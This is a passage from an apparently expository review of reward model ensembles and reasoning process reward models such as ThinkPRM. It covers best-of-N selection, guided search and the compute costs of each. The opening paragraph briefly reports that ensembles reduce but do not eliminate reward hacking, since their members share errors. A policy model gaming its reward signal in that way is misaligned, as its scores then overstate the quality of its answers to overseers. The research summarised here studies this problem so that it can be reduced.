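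Experiments with trained reward models that score finished answers gave similar results. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that combining several models cautiously almost eliminated over-optimisation in best-of-N. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because the models shared some errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training, than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Most designers can't afford to pretrain several models, so they would have to combine critics from different developers.

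### Critics that reason before scoring

An ordinary PRM scores a partial solution immediately. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained a critic, ThinkPRM, that first writes out a check of each step. For training data, they had another model write such checks and kept those whose verdicts agreed with human labels. This used about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on mathematical solutions.

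ThinkPRM did better than ordinary PRMs and prompted judges in both best-of-N and guided search on mathematics. It also carried over to new subjects, beating ordinary PRMs trained on all of PRM800K by 8% on a subset of a science benchmark and by 4.5% on a subset of a programming benchmark. On a subset of ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, it was 7.2% better at judging solutions than a prompted judge using the same number of tokens. Both of these critics reason in words, so the difference suggests that ThinkPRM's training helped as well as its reasoning.

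Writing out a check takes far more computing than producing one number, and a tree search has to do it at every node it scores. Chen and colleagues left such critics out of their study of checking intervals because they are inefficient when computing is limited. A designer could call a reasoning critic less often, and the same study offers some support for this. With a strong writing model and plenty of computing, a larger PRM that checked every second step reached higher accuracy than a smaller one that checked every step.

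Higher average accuracy doesn't show how well a critic judges the few candidates it scores highest, which decide the result of a large search. The earlier tests of software critics also showed that reasoning can't supply missing evidence.
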